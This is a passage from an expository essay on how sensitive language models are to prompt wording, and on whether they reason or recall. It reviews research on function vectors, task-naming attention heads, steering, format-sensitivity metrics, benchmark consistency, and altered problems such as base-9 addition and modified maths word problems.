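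2. Shuffle the answers in the examples so that no rule connects the pairs. The model should now give the correct answer a lower probability.
3. Run the model on a shuffled prompt, but replace one head's output with its average from step 1. This is a form of activation patching, which means copying internal activity from one run into another to see what it causes. The head's score is P(correct answer with the patch) − P(correct answer without it).
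4. Do the same for every head, average the scores over many prompts and tasks, and keep the heads with the highest scores. For GPT-J, Todd and colleagues kept 10 heads out of 448.
5. Add together those heads' average outputs on the antonym prompts. The total is the function vector for antonyms.

The researchers tested a function vector by adding it to the hidden state of the last token about a third of the way through the network. The averages below cover six tasks, including antonyms, capital cities, plurals and translation into French.

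| Model | No examples | No examples, with vector | Shuffled examples | Shuffled examples, with vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 5.5% | 57.5% | 39.1% | 90.8% |
| GPT-NeoX | 6.7% | 57.1% | 32.5% | 90.7% |
| Llama 2 70B | 8.2% | 83.8% | 52.3% | 96.5% |

These figures include only questions that the model could answer with ten correct examples, so they measure how much of an existing ability the vector brings out. A cruder method, adding the average of the whole hidden state, raised GPT-J only to 9.5% with no examples, so choosing the right heads made a large difference.

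The vectors also worked in ordinary sentences. Todd and colleagues gave GPT-J openings such as "When I think of x, I usually", with a word in place of x. The model never produced the antonym without the antonym vector, but did so 61.1% of the time with it. Even when the text was worded to elicit a synonym, the vector raised the share of antonyms from 2.4% to 52.7%.

Adding a vector in the late layers had much less effect. Todd and colleagues concluded that the vector triggers a computation in the layers that follow, and they compared it to a reference to a function in a computer program. Their account closely resembles the description of keys and vector programs that Chollet published in the same month.

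It is weaker support for his claim that models lack understanding. A function vector identifies the task but does not track its variables, such as the carry in a sum.

### Do instructions and examples lead to the same place?

An instruction and a set of examples can specify the same task while sharing almost no text. If a model has a single internal representation of the task, both should activate it.

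In *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025) adapted the method of Todd and colleagues to instructions. An instruction has no answers to shuffle, so for comparison they used text that carried no information about the task: text from Wikipedia, random sequences of tokens about as probable as the instruction, and instructions for a different task. They worked with 50 tasks and selected the 20 highest-scoring heads for each style of prompt.

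The method produced working vectors from instructions. With no examples in the prompt, these vectors raised accuracy from below 20% to above 50% in the best models. But the top 20 heads for instructions and for examples were mostly different, with 7 shared in Llama 3.2 3B and 4 in Llama 3.1 8B. That overlap is still well above chance, since two random sets of 20 from the 1,024 heads in Llama 3.1 8B would share about 0.4 on average.

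Adding both vectors usually worked better than adding either one, which suggests that they carry different information. However, adding the same vector twice did about as well in some cases, so part of the gain came from adding a larger vector. Davidson and colleagues also found that heads identified with instructions were fairly useful for building vectors from examples, but the reverse usually worked less well. They acknowledge that their failure to find a common representation does not prove that none exists.

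Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) found a better candidate for one in *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*. They started from the kind of failure Chollet had in mind: Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on the same set of antonyms could vary fourfold depending on the prompt. They then searched for attention heads whose output names the task, using the "logit lens", which translates internal activity into the vocabulary words it most favours. Given a request for the capital of Japan, one head's output translated into words such as "cities" and "towns". The same head gave "cities" when the prompt contained only pairs of countries and capitals, and "companies" when the task was to name a product's maker.

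Yang and colleagues call these lexical task heads. For a given task, instructions and examples shared 73% of them on average. To test what the heads do, the researchers patched their average activity into a bare prompt such as "Japan:". Activity from instructions and activity from examples had similar effects, but activity from a related task, such as naming a country's currency, did not help in the same way. The patch recovered 10% to 90% of the model's performance, depending on the task.

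Other heads, called "retrieval heads", supply the answer. Their outputs translate into "Tokyo", for example. Strengthening the lexical task heads made more retrieval heads produce the correct answer, so naming the task seems to control which fact about Japan the model retrieves.

#### Two ways for a prompt to fail

In this account, a prompt can fail because its task signal is weak. For example, a model asked which company made the Bluesmobile, the car from *The Blues Brothers*, may give the film's title instead of Dodge because it associates the two names. Prompts that worked activated more lexical task heads, and activated them more strongly, than prompts that failed. Adding examples had a similar effect, and stronger activity went with higher accuracy in 14 of the 17 tasks.

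Correlation alone could mean that easy prompts happen to produce strong activity. Yang and colleagues therefore replaced the activity of the lexical task heads on failed prompts with the average from successful prompts, and scaled it up. This made some of the failed prompts succeed, but not all. The model's weights stayed the same, so where the change worked, the model must already have had what it needed to answer.

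A model can also fail when an example in the prompt fits a competing task. One prompt paired Siri with Apple and Hwasong-6, a missile, with North Korea, which is both the missile's maker and its country. When asked about the Bluesmobile, the model answered "America" instead of naming a company. Prompts with this ambiguous pair produced weaker activity for "company" and stronger activity for "country" than prompts with clear examples.

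#### Fitting the two results together

Davidson and Yang's teams mostly studied different heads. Davidson and colleagues ranked heads by how much they affected the answer, averaged over all tasks. Yang and colleagues selected heads separately for each task, based on the words the heads' outputs translated into. They compared these heads with the top 20 function-vector heads in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and found little overlap. Instructions and examples can therefore use mostly different function-vector heads while sharing heads that name the task.

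The two searches may have found different things because a search for readable words would miss heads that carry a task in a form the logit lens cannot decode. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) reports function vectors of this kind that can still steer a model.

The size of the shared part is less certain. The 73% figure depends on a generous definition, since a head counts if, for at least 10% of the prompts, just one of its top ten words is on a list of task words. Yang and colleagues got comparable results with word lists written by other language models, which makes it less likely that they chose the words to suit the finding. But patching recovered 10% of performance on one task and 90% on another, so it did not capture everything that represents a task. The experiments used small open models and mostly one-word answers, although the mechanism can also affect longer outputs. In a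 further test, strengthening the "Python" heads made a model switch from JavaScript to Python.

Davidson's result gives Chollet some support. If instructions and examples work through mostly different heads, they resemble different keys, and a user has good reason to try both. But using different heads for the same task does not show that the model fails to understand it. Following the instruction "give the opposite" is different from working out the rule from three pairs of words, but a person who does either may understand opposites.

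Yang's result is a bigger problem for the argument. The repaired prompts show that even when a model can do a task, a user may have to search for a good wording because the first one activates that task too weakly.

Chollet could still point out that most of these tasks require only recall. No procedure can work out that Tokyo is the capital of Japan, and the same is true of currencies, athletes' sports and most translations. Heads that identify a task and heads that retrieve an answer would both be consistent with his view of the model as a database. That is a fair defence, but a model would show the same sensitivity to wording if a weak task signal came before a general procedure for addition.

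### Steering a model without a prompt

Function vectors and patching change a model's internal state directly, which a prompt cannot do. Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) proved in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* that the usual method of steering puts a model into a state that no prompt can produce, except in cases that have probability zero.

The basic reason is that internal states can vary continuously, but there are only finitely many prompts up to a given length. These prompts can therefore produce only finitely many states, and adding a random vector to one of those states has zero probability of giving exactly another.

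In practice, however, steering vectors are not random. Researchers usually compute one by taking a model's average state on one set of prompts and subtracting its average on a contrasting set. The vector therefore depends on the same weights as the states it will change, which might conceivably make a steered state match one that a prompt produces. To exclude this, Mishra and colleagues treat the squared distance between a steered state and the state some other prompt produces as a function of the model's weights. If the network's components are smooth enough, this function is analytic, meaning that a power series describes it near every point. An analytic function is zero either everywhere or only on a set with no volume. The researchers find weights for which the distance is not zero, so exact matches have probability zero. They also show that if a vector is built to force a match at one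 token, the states will almost surely not match at the next.

Exact matching is a very strict standard. A random number between 0 and 1 is almost surely not a fraction with a denominator below 1,000, but there is always such a fraction within a thousandth of it. Similarly, a prompt might produce a state so close to a steered one that the model gives the same answers. Mishra and colleagues leave near matches for future work, and their proof does not cover quantized models, which store numbers at reduced precision.

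They also build on an earlier proof that two different prompts almost surely never produce exactly the same state. "What is 36 plus 59?" and "Add 36 and 59" would therefore fail the test too. Anyone looking for a shared representation has to test whether two states are similar in the ways that affect the answer, as Yang and colleagues did with patching.

Because of the theorem, a vector that works well does not guarantee that some prompt would work equally well, so an internal intervention cannot substitute for testing a prompt. Todd and colleagues had separate evidence that prompting worked, because they tested only questions that the model could answer from a prompt with examples. Yang and colleagues likewise took their patches from prompts that had succeeded, but scaling up the activity may have taken it beyond anything a prompt produces.

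Mishra and colleagues use their theorem to criticise a proposal by Bigelow and colleagues that prompting and steering are two ways of changing the same beliefs. In that proposal, examples in the prompt add evidence about the task, while a steering vector changes the task's initial probability. The theorem shows that the two methods do not produce identical internal states. The proposal could still be right about behaviour, since two different states can give the same probabilities to every task and every answer.

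## Rewording a problem without changing it

Chollet's argument depends on the claim that models do better with some wordings than with others. Researchers measure this prompt sensitivity by rewording or reformatting a prompt, keeping the problem the same, and seeing how much the score changes. In early studies, a change as small as a colon could make the difference between a model passing and failing a task. By 2025, the best reasoning models scored almost the same on a thousand law-school admission questions with three very different prompts. Models have improved, but scoring errors inflated some early sensitivity figures, and some later tests may be too easy to reveal a difference.

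### Spread, average and worst case

Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, changed only the formatting of few-shot prompts. They varied the capital letters in labels such as "Passage" and "Answer", the punctuation after each label, and the spacing between fields. The instruction, examples and questions stayed the same. Their measure is the performance spread:

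spread = accuracy with the best format − accuracy with the worst format

The median spread was 7.5 percentage points across 53 tasks, each tested with 10 random formats. The largest spread, for LLaMA-2-13B, was 76 points. GPT-3.5 had a median of 6.4 points and a maximum of 56 over 320 formats. These medians are not directly comparable, because a spread can only grow as researchers add formats. Format still had a substantial effect with larger models, more examples or extra training on instructions.

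A spread depends entirely on the two most extreme results. Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024), in *State of What Art?*, also looked at the average. They tested 20 models on 39 tasks, with about 200 paraphrases of the instruction for most tasks. On a rhyming task, the open model Vicuna-13B scored 74% with its best paraphrase but averaged only 15%. Someone who wants to know what the model can do might care about the first figure, and someone who has to type a prompt without testing it should care about the second. Mizrahi and colleagues combine them in a single score:

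combined score = best × (1 − (best − average))

For Vicuna this gives 0.74 × (1 − 0.59) ≈ 0.30. The search problem described earlier also affects the best score, so they advise checking the winning prompt on new questions.

Tiny edits to a prompt sometimes changed a model's score greatly. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 4% when asked which of two words was longer, and 70% when the same prompt had quotation marks around the words. OpenAI's older text-davinci-002 scored 8% on a rhyming question with a comma before the two options, and 85% with a colon.

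But some of these edits arguably change the question. "Compare the length of river and street" could be about rivers and streets, and adding quotation marks around the two nouns makes clear that it is about words. Similarly, "Which word is a rhyme for 'cat', 'hat' or 'dog'?" could be a request for a new word that rhymes with any of the three, and adding a colon after "cat" turns the other two into options. A person might also hesitate over the original prompts.

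Ambiguity cannot explain every effect of rewording. In another rhyming prompt, changing "the word" to "a word" raised text-davinci-002's score from 3% to 78%. The cause could be a weak task signal, like the one Yang and colleagues found in Llama, or it could be the scoring. Guessing between two words should give about 50%, so a model that scores 3% is probably answering a different question or writing its answers in a form that the scoring program rejects.

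A third measure is a model's worst result across paraphrases of the same request. Cao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *On the Worst Prompt Performance of Large Language Models*, wrote ten paraphrases of each of a varied set of user requests and compared models' answers with GPT-4's. Llama-2-70B-chat's win rate was 29.2% on average, 9.4% when counting only its worst result for each request, and 54.9% when counting only its best. Different models did badly on different paraphrases, and almost no paraphrase was the worst for every model. This fits Chollet's picture of a search for keys, since a key that works for one model may fail for another.

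### Separating wording from chance

Taking the best and worst of many results also picks out good and bad luck. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of winning on every request, whatever the wording, and each result is either a win or a loss. It would lose with all 11 wordings about 2% of the time (0.7¹¹), so the best case would average about 98% and the worst case almost 0%, even though wording has no effect. Cao and colleagues used graded scores, which should make the distortion much smaller, but a worst-case figure still needs to be compared with the worst case from repeated runs of a single prompt.

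Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, divides the variation in a model's scores into two parts:

total variance = variance between questions + variance between answers to the same question

The first part arises because some questions are harder than others. Researchers can reduce it by comparing results question by question, because a hard question is then hard on both sides of the comparison. The second arises because models usually sample tokens at random, so the same prompt can produce different answers. Researchers can reduce this part by running each prompt many times and averaging the results.

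HumanEval is a programming test with 164 questions. Wang calculates that a model scoring around 50% on it must differ from another by about 11 points before a simple comparison of their totals is statistically significant. Matching the questions and averaging the answers reduces the required difference to 2 to 4 points. Wang compared models with each other, but the same reasoning applies to two prompts for one model.

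Chance can make a model look very sensitive to wording on individual questions. If a model answers a question correctly 80% of the time, two runs of the same prompt will differ in correctness about 32% of the time, since 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32. A new wording has an effect only if it makes the results differ more often than that.

*Are LLMs Positionally Consistent Ordinal Classifiers?* (2026) used this kind of baseline. The researchers counted how many answers changed when they ran the same prompt twice, and how many changed when they reversed the order of the labels. Reversing the labels had a significantly larger effect in six of ten models. In the other four, chance hid an effect that appeared when the researchers turned random sampling off. Three of those four had changed 13% to 16% of their answers between two runs of the same prompt.

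A model can also answer consistently when a prompt is repeated but differently when it is reworded. *When Stability Fails* (2026) describes a task in which models chose 20 genes from a table of experimental results. For some models, two similar prompts produced almost entirely different lists, although each prompt produced nearly the same list every time. The prompts differed slightly in emphasis, so some of the change may have been legitimate.

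### How much came from the scoring

In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argued that much of the reported sensitivity came from rigid scoring. They tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates and scored the results in two ways.

The traditional method for multiple-choice questions compares the probabilities a model gives to the listed options, without having it write an answer. For open questions, a program usually extracts an answer from the response using fixed rules. Hua and colleagues compared these methods with a judge, a second language model used to check whether each response meant the same as the correct answer.

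The difference was largest on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions unrelated to Chollet's puzzles. With the traditional method, the accuracy of Google's Gemma-2 ranged from 25% to 90% across the 12 templates, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points. With the judge, the standard deviation was 0.5 points. (The paper gives the range with the judge as 17 points, but 12 scores with that standard deviation cannot differ by more than about 2.5, so 17 is probably a misprint for 1.7.) The judge also raised the average correlation between the templates' rankings of the four open models from 0.30 to 0.92.

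Fixed rules worked well on a mathematics benchmark, where the scoring program could recognise that two differently written expressions were equal. Its scores showed about as little sensitivity to rewording as the judge's did.

This matters for the older results because Sclar and colleagues' main figures also came from ranking the probabilities of the options. They found even larger spreads when a program checked the models' written answers. However, Hua and colleagues tested newer models on mostly different tasks, so their study cannot show how much of the 76-point spread came from scoring. A model that gives the right answer in an unexpected form has failed to follow a formatting instruction, which is weak evidence about whether it understood the problem.

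Human annotators then checked the judge's decisions on 50 questions from each benchmark and largely agreed with them. But wording still mattered for individual questions. All 12 templates led to the same verdict, right or wrong, on 73% of questions overall and on only 52% of questions from GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. The models always chose the most probable token, so random sampling cannot explain why verdicts differed on the other 27% of questions overall.

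Hua and colleagues treat 73% as high agreement, and it may well be, because agreement across all 12 templates is hard to reach. If each template had a 2.6% chance of changing the verdict on a question, independently of the others, all 12 would agree on about 73% of questions. The same figure could also come from a minority of questions that are very sensitive to wording. The low agreement on GPQA suggests that hard questions are more sensitive.

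### Eight reasoning models on the LSAT

In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, Ku (2026) tested eight reasoning models on the Law School Admission Test, which consists of multiple-choice questions about arguments and passages of text. The main comparison used 1,037 questions from ten past tests and three styles of prompt. The first was a brief introduction to the question and a request for the answer. The second cast the model as an LSAT instructor with a perfect score and prescribed steps such as identifying the premises and eliminating each wrong option. The third was an instruction to reply with only a single letter.

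| Model | Plain question | Expert and steps | Letter only | Comparisons equivalent within 2 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 98.8% | 98.6% | 98.6% | 9 of 9 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 97.9% | 98.0% | 97.8% | 9 of 9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 98.6% | 97.8% | 98.2% | 8 of 9 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.7% | 97.7% | 97.9% | 8 of 9 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 97.2% | 96.5% | 97.0% | 5 of 9 |
| QwQ-32B | 93.2% | 93.3% | 93.2% | 4 of 9 |
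| DeepSeek-R1 Distill 7B | 56.7% | 57.9% | 56.6% | 0 of 9 |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distill Llama 8B | 63.2% | 61.7% | 62.7% | 0 of 9 |

The last column, which gives the equivalence test results, is the most useful. An ordinary significance test can fail to find a difference because the data are too noisy. An equivalence test instead assumes that the difference is at least two points and checks whether the data rule that out. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 passed this test in every comparison. The two small models' totals hardly changed, but they failed every comparison because their answers varied too much to rule out a two-point difference.

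These results support the earlier prediction that "think step by step" should matter less for models that already write out steps. Prescribing a method for GPT-5 did not improve its score, and asking for only a letter did little harm because the model could still reason before replying. When Ku turned this reasoning off, GPT-5's score fell from 98.8% to 95.5% and Claude Opus 4's from 97.9% to 95.4%. A useful next experiment would compare the three prompts again with reasoning turned off.

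The models may have seen the 1,037 questions during training, so Ku also tested them on the 77 questions of the April 2025 test, which came out after the training data of all eight models ended. Kimi K2 Thinking answered all 77 correctly with the plain prompt, and DeepSeek-R1 did so with each of the other two prompts. With the plain prompt, each of the six larger models scored within 3 points of its result on the older questions, so stored answers to particular questions are unlikely to explain much of their accuracy. But the LSAT reuses the same kinds of argument from year to year, and a model could have learned those patterns well enough to recognise them under any prompt.

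### What a score near 98% can hide

A prompt's effect is hard to see in the score of a model that gets almost everything right. Suppose a bad wording halves the odds of a correct answer. A model at 50% has even odds, which become 1 to 2, so its score drops to 33%. A model at 98% has odds of 49 to 1, which become 24.5 to 1, so its score drops only to 96.1%. The same change in odds lowers the first score by 17 points and the second by 1.9, which is just inside Ku's two-point margin.

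Differences between prompts are easier to see in errors than in correct answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro got 14 or 15 questions wrong with the plain prompt and 23 wrong with the expert prompt, an increase of more than half. Most of the increase was in logical reasoning, where the difference between prompts was statistically significant, but one such result among so many tests could easily be due to chance. GPT-5's errors rose only from about 12 to 14, so there is no sign of an effect this large for that model.

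A steady total can also hide changes in opposite directions. To catch these, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ProSA*, measured sensitivity separately for each question. They took every pair of prompts and counted how often one led to a right answer and the other to a wrong one:

sensitivity of a question = pairs of prompts that disagree / all pairs of prompts

If 6 of 12 prompts succeed, 36 of the 66 pairs disagree and the sensitivity is 0.55. A second question with the same sensitivity might fail on exactly the prompts where the first succeeds, and the average across the two questions would then be the same for every prompt. Zhuo and colleagues also found that models were less sensitive when they gave the correct answer a high probability, as one would expect if small changes in wording matter mostly when two answers are almost equally probable.

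In Ku's small models, the total score could stay almost the same while many individual results changed. When Ku shuffled the order of the answer options, the 7-billion-parameter model's score went from 56.7% to 57.5%, but 150 right answers became wrong and 158 wrong answers became right, so 30% of its results changed. Much of this was probably chance, because when Ku ran an unchanged prompt five times, the model gave the same answer every time on only 35% of questions. For GPT-5, the figure was 93%, and shuffling the options changed only five results.

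The ceiling therefore does not invalidate Ku's finding for the strongest models. If wording had a large effect on many questions, GPT-5 could not have scored above 98% with all three prompts. But the test cannot show how the model would behave on questions that are difficult for it, which is where Hua and colleagues found the least agreement.

### Getting easy questions right every time

For *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) wrote questions that are easy for people and measured how reliably a model could answer them correctly. The benchmark's 544 prompts form 136 families, each with an original question and three variants that might rename things, reorder clauses or change the layout of a picture. The variants require the same skill, but some have a different answer, so this is a broader test than rewording alone.

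Kelly and colleagues ran each prompt six times. If c of n runs are correct, the chance that at least one of k runs chosen from them is correct is

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

and the chance that all k are correct is

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. Suppose that a model is right five times out of six. Its single-try score, pass@1, is 83%. Its pass@4 is 100%, because any four runs must include a correct one, while its pass^4 is 5/15, or 33%. The score for a family multiplies the pass^4 scores of its four prompts, so it measures whether a model succeeds on all 16 tries.

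The table gives the results for the five best models. The last column shows their family scores calculated as if errors occurred independently on every try.

| Model | Single try | All 16 tries | All 16, if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% | 70% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 86.9% | 65% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% | 59% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 83.4% | 59% |
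| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% | 49% |

On average, these models succeeded on all 16 tries 85.8% of the time. If errors were independent, a typical single-try score of 97% would make that rate about 61% (0.97¹⁶). The failures must therefore cluster in certain problems.

Failures cluster mainly in single prompts. If a model either always solved a prompt or never did, and failures on different prompts were independent, the expected score would be 0.97⁴, or 89%, which is close to the actual average. Failing one prompt only weakly predicted failing the others in its family. Among the 12 best models, 61% to 85% of the families with any failure had failures on just one prompt.

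A model that couldn't count objects, for example, should fail a whole family, so this pattern counts against a general lack of ability. Models from different companies tended to fail on the same prompt, which makes the pattern less clear evidence that models have narrow procedures that work for some versions of a problem and not others. In one spatial reasoning family, 15 of the 18 models tested had trouble with the same variant, which accounted for 78 failed runs. The other three prompts together accounted for 11. By contrast, Cao and colleagues found almost no overlap between different models' worst paraphrases. The overlap here suggests that something in those particular prompts is hard to see or easy to misread, although models trained on similar data might also share the same gaps.

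Mistakes in visual perception, often miscounted objects or misjudged positions, accounted for 73% of wrong answers. The nine best models scored between 83% and 97% on families that contained only text, and between 64% and 89% on those with images. Another 8% of wrong answers came from models solving the familiar version of a puzzle instead of the altered one they were given, or accepting a false premise.

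The benchmark also makes models look less reliable than they would be on ordinary easy questions. Kelly and colleagues kept a prompt only if at least one model from a small test group got it wrong at least once. Most of the 18 models in the final results came out later, so the prompts were not chosen for those models' own mistakes, but they probably share some weaknesses with the test group.

Perfect consistency is also not a reasonable condition for understanding. People working without tools got 90.8% of the original questions right, a lower single-try score than any of the five models in the table. Kelly and colleagues attributed all of their mistakes to human error, and nobody would conclude from those mistakes that people cannot count. Nobody tested people on whole families, but if their mistakes were independent, a person with that accuracy would get four prompts right in a row only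 68% of the time.

The text questions are more relevant than the visual ones to a dispute about rules and variables. Gemini 4 Carbon succeeded on all 16 tries 97.5% of the time on mathematical and algorithmic families at high reasoning effort, but only 55.1% of the time at low effort. The same change made a difference of only 3.1 points on visual questions. So a large part of this model's consistency on symbolic tasks comes from the working it does before it answers. This agrees with Ku's results, and it makes old measurements of prompt sensitivity a poor guide to current reasoning models.

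### Training a model to ignore wording

Developers can also train models to be less sensitive to wording. The simplest method is to show a model many paraphrases of each instruction. Sadrieh (2026), in *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, compared this method with several alternatives on four models.

Sadrieh found that, on average, 54% of the variation on individual questions came from the combination of a particular template with a particular question. Templates rarely lowered scores on every question, and few were best or worst throughout. This makes it hard to find one right prompt for a task, because a wording that helps with one question may hurt with another.

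In ordinary training, each paraphrase produces a gradient, a list of small proposed changes to the model's weights, and the software averages these gradients. Sadrieh found that for 57% of the weights, at least two paraphrases produced changes in opposite directions. Suppose three paraphrases produce changes of +3, +2 and −2 for one weight. The average is +1, so most of the change cancels out. Sadrieh's methods find the direction with more support, drop the changes in the other direction, and average the rest, which gives +2.5. One version also discards very small changes first, and another discards changes at random and scales up the remainder.

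When training could change all of a model's weights, these methods nearly halved the variation between templates on individual questions, with little loss of accuracy. Standard training on paraphrases improved accuracy more but did not reliably make individual answers more stable.

Two other methods explicitly rewarded consistency. One penalised a model for giving different output probabilities for different wordings of the same problem, and the other was designed to make its internal states for those wordings more alike. Both worked on data like the training data, but the improvements did not carry over to the test data. Sadrieh found that the second method had mostly grouped prompts by answer rather than by meaning.

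That failure shows why stability produced by training is weak evidence of structure. A model rewarded for answering "What is 36 plus 59?" and "Add 36 and 59" in the same way could learn to represent the sum once and use it for both, or it could learn to link both sentences to a stored 95. If the reward depended only on consistency, the model would satisfy it even by giving the wrong answer, 85, every time.

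Sadrieh's own methods look more promising because they keep the changes that most paraphrases support, and paraphrases share the same task. Testing the model on wordings it never saw in training would show whether the stability extends beyond the listed paraphrases. But paraphrases also share the same answer, so the model could still be recognising a familiar question and recalling its answer.

Researchers can also check whether a model processes a question in the same way under different wordings. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) does this for 50 open models by measuring which combinations of words in a question influence the output, and how much this changes with the template. Models with more stable combinations also tended to give more consistent answers. This is better evidence than matching answers alone, since it suggests that stable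 models often use the question in a similar way each time. But a stored sum would also depend on the combination of "36" and "59" under every template, so a researcher would have to find the carry to distinguish addition from recall.

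## Altered problems and problems with no published answer

Rewording a sum cannot show whether a model is adding or recalling a memorised table, because both give the same answer. An altered problem can, because it looks like a familiar problem but changes a rule or fact that determines the answer. A model that works from the task structure should give the new answer, while one that responds to the familiar wording should give the old one.

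A model may also give a wrong answer that is not the old one. This is harder to interpret, because the new version may be more difficult or the model may have misread it. A fall in accuracy therefore gives only an upper limit on how often the model recalled the old answer. If it gets 60% of altered problems right, it may have recalled the old answer for as many as 40% of them, or for none. The share of problems on which the model gives the old answer is much more informative, but some of the best-known studies report only accuracy.

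### Adding in base 9

27 + 62 is 89 in base 10 but 100 in base 9, where a carry happens at nine. The units (7 + 2) leave 0 and carry 1, and the next column (2 + 6 + 1) does the same. A model that added in base 10 would answer 89, which is impossible in base 9 because there is no digit 9. Some sums, such as 31 + 52, are useless for this test because they need no carry. The answer is 83 in both bases, so a model could ignore the instruction to use base 9 and still be right.

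*Reasoning or Reciting?* gave GPT-4 and three other models 1,000 two-digit sums in each base. A model might fail these only because it had not understood "base 9", so the researchers also asked each model which number comes after a given one. In base 9, for example, 20 comes after 18. Counting depends on the same rule as adding but is much easier. The table shows GPT-4's results with a prompt to think step by step.

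| Base | Counting check | Sums, no examples | Sums, 1 example | Sums, 16 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 98.0% | 60.2% | 97.3% | 99.9% |
| 9 | 90.0% | 38.6% | 48.1% | 88.4% |
| 10 | 100.0% | 98.2% | 99.7% | 99.9% |
| 11 | 91.0% | 56.5% | 25.7% | 86.9% |
| 16 | 100.0% | 74.0% | 49.1% | 88.7% |

With no examples, GPT-4 got 90% of the base-9 counting questions right but only 38.6% of the sums, so it mostly understood the rule but could not apply it reliably. An early version of Claude scored 99.8% on sums in base 10 and 0.2% in base 9 when it answered directly. But it also got more than half of the counting questions wrong, so it may have failed the base-9 sums because it did not understand the prompt.

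GPT-4 did better in bases 8 and 16, which are common in computing, than in bases 9 and 11, even though 9 and 11 are closer to 10. One would expect this if it had learned a separate, narrow procedure for each familiar base.

The results with examples make this less clear. One worked sum raised GPT-4's base-8 score from 60.2% to 97.3%, so the model must already have had most of what it needed to add in base 8. Base 9 needed more examples, but the score reached 88.4% with 16, far too few to contain the answers to 1,000 other sums. (One example lowered the score in bases 11 and 16, perhaps because they use letters as digits.) A low score on an altered problem can therefore mean that the prompt failed to bring out an ability, a weakness shared by the tests of prompt sensitivity. The researchers accept that they can never rule out a better prompt, though they doubt that one would close the whole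 gap.

They also saw a sign of memorisation in longer sums. From two digits to four, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 98.2% to 83.4% in base 10 and from 38.6% to 14.6% in base 9. They argued that extra digits should matter less if answers come from memory. But there are 81 million ordered pairs of four-digit numbers, and no model has seen most of those sums, so a well-practised procedure better explains the smaller drop in base 10. The base-9 scores also look like those of an unreliable procedure, since doubling the number of columns should roughly square the chance of success, and 0.386² is 0.149, close to the observed 14.6%.

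The effect also appeared outside arithmetic. GPT-4 correctly predicted the output of 73.5% of Python programs, but only 24.8% when the prompt said that lists started at position 1 instead of 0. Its accuracy in logical deduction fell less, from 98.8% to 82.7%, when the premises contradicted common sense. The paper concludes that reasoning and reciting lie on a continuum, which fits these results better than pure reasoning or pure reciting does.

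### New numbers in old maths problems

A milder alteration changes the quantities but keeps the solution method. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 questions from GSM8K, a popular set of school maths problems, into templates and generated 50 versions of each, with new names and numbers. This detects a model that has stored the answers, but not one that has stored a template for each kind of story, because the same steps still work.

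The strongest models in the paper scored about the same on the new versions as on the original questions, although the paper became well known for concluding that language models cannot do genuine logical reasoning. GPT-4o went from 95.0% to 94.9%, and o1-mini rose from 93.0% to 94.5%. Smaller models lost more. Gemma 2 9B, for example, fell from 87.0% to 79.1%. Even these losses are uncertain, because each original score comes from only 100 questions. For a model that is right 85% of the time, that gives a margin of error of about 7 points either way, which is larger than most of the drops. Mirzadeh and colleagues found most of the drops significant with their own test but conceded that they are not significant under another test that critics prefer.

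A second experiment added a clause that doesn't affect the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday, and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The answer is 190, but o1-mini and Llama 3 8B both subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. GPT-4o's average fell to 63.1%, and o1-preview, the best model in the study, scored 77.4%.

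This is much better evidence of templates. The numbers were new, so 185 could not have come from a stored text, but it could have come from a habit of turning "smaller" into subtraction. Some of the other clauses were less fair tests. One problem asked what Liam should pay now, "assuming that due to inflation, prices were 10% cheaper last year", and o1-preview took 10% off. That is wrong, but school problems seldom include unnecessary numbers, and the word "assuming" suggests that this one matters.

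Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners*, ran a similar test on more recent reasoning models. They used three open models trained on DeepSeek-R1's worked solutions, and GSM8K problems in 11 languages. They kept only the problems that a model could answer without writing any reasoning, since those are the most likely to be memorised. They then changed one number in each problem and directly counted how often the model still gave the old answer.

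In English, the largest model still gave the old answer to 32% of the edited problems when it had to answer at once, and to 20% when it could reason first. Both figures overstate recall, because a problem counted if any of ten attempts matched the old answer, and about 10% of the edits didn't change the answer. Up to half of that 20% may therefore be correct. Paraphrasing the problems without changing their meaning did little harm. The same model got 99% right with written reasoning and 81% without it. Liu and colleagues conclude that these models remember some answers but mostly recompute them. Reasoning seems to help a model detect that a familiar problem has been changed.

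### Thirty riddles without their tricks

In one riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Sunday, stays one night and rides out on Sunday. The traditional explanation is that Sunday is the name of his horse. Changing the second Sunday to Monday removes the puzzle, because he then leaves the day after he arrives.

Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026), in *The Riddle Riddle*, built 30 such pairs, each with a real riddle and a version that keeps the style but removes the trick. They gave every item to nine models ten times, asking for one definitive answer and a one-sentence explanation. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded the 5,400 responses and agreed well with a person who independently graded 240 of them. The researchers also gave 100 adults six items each, to answer on paper with no time limit.

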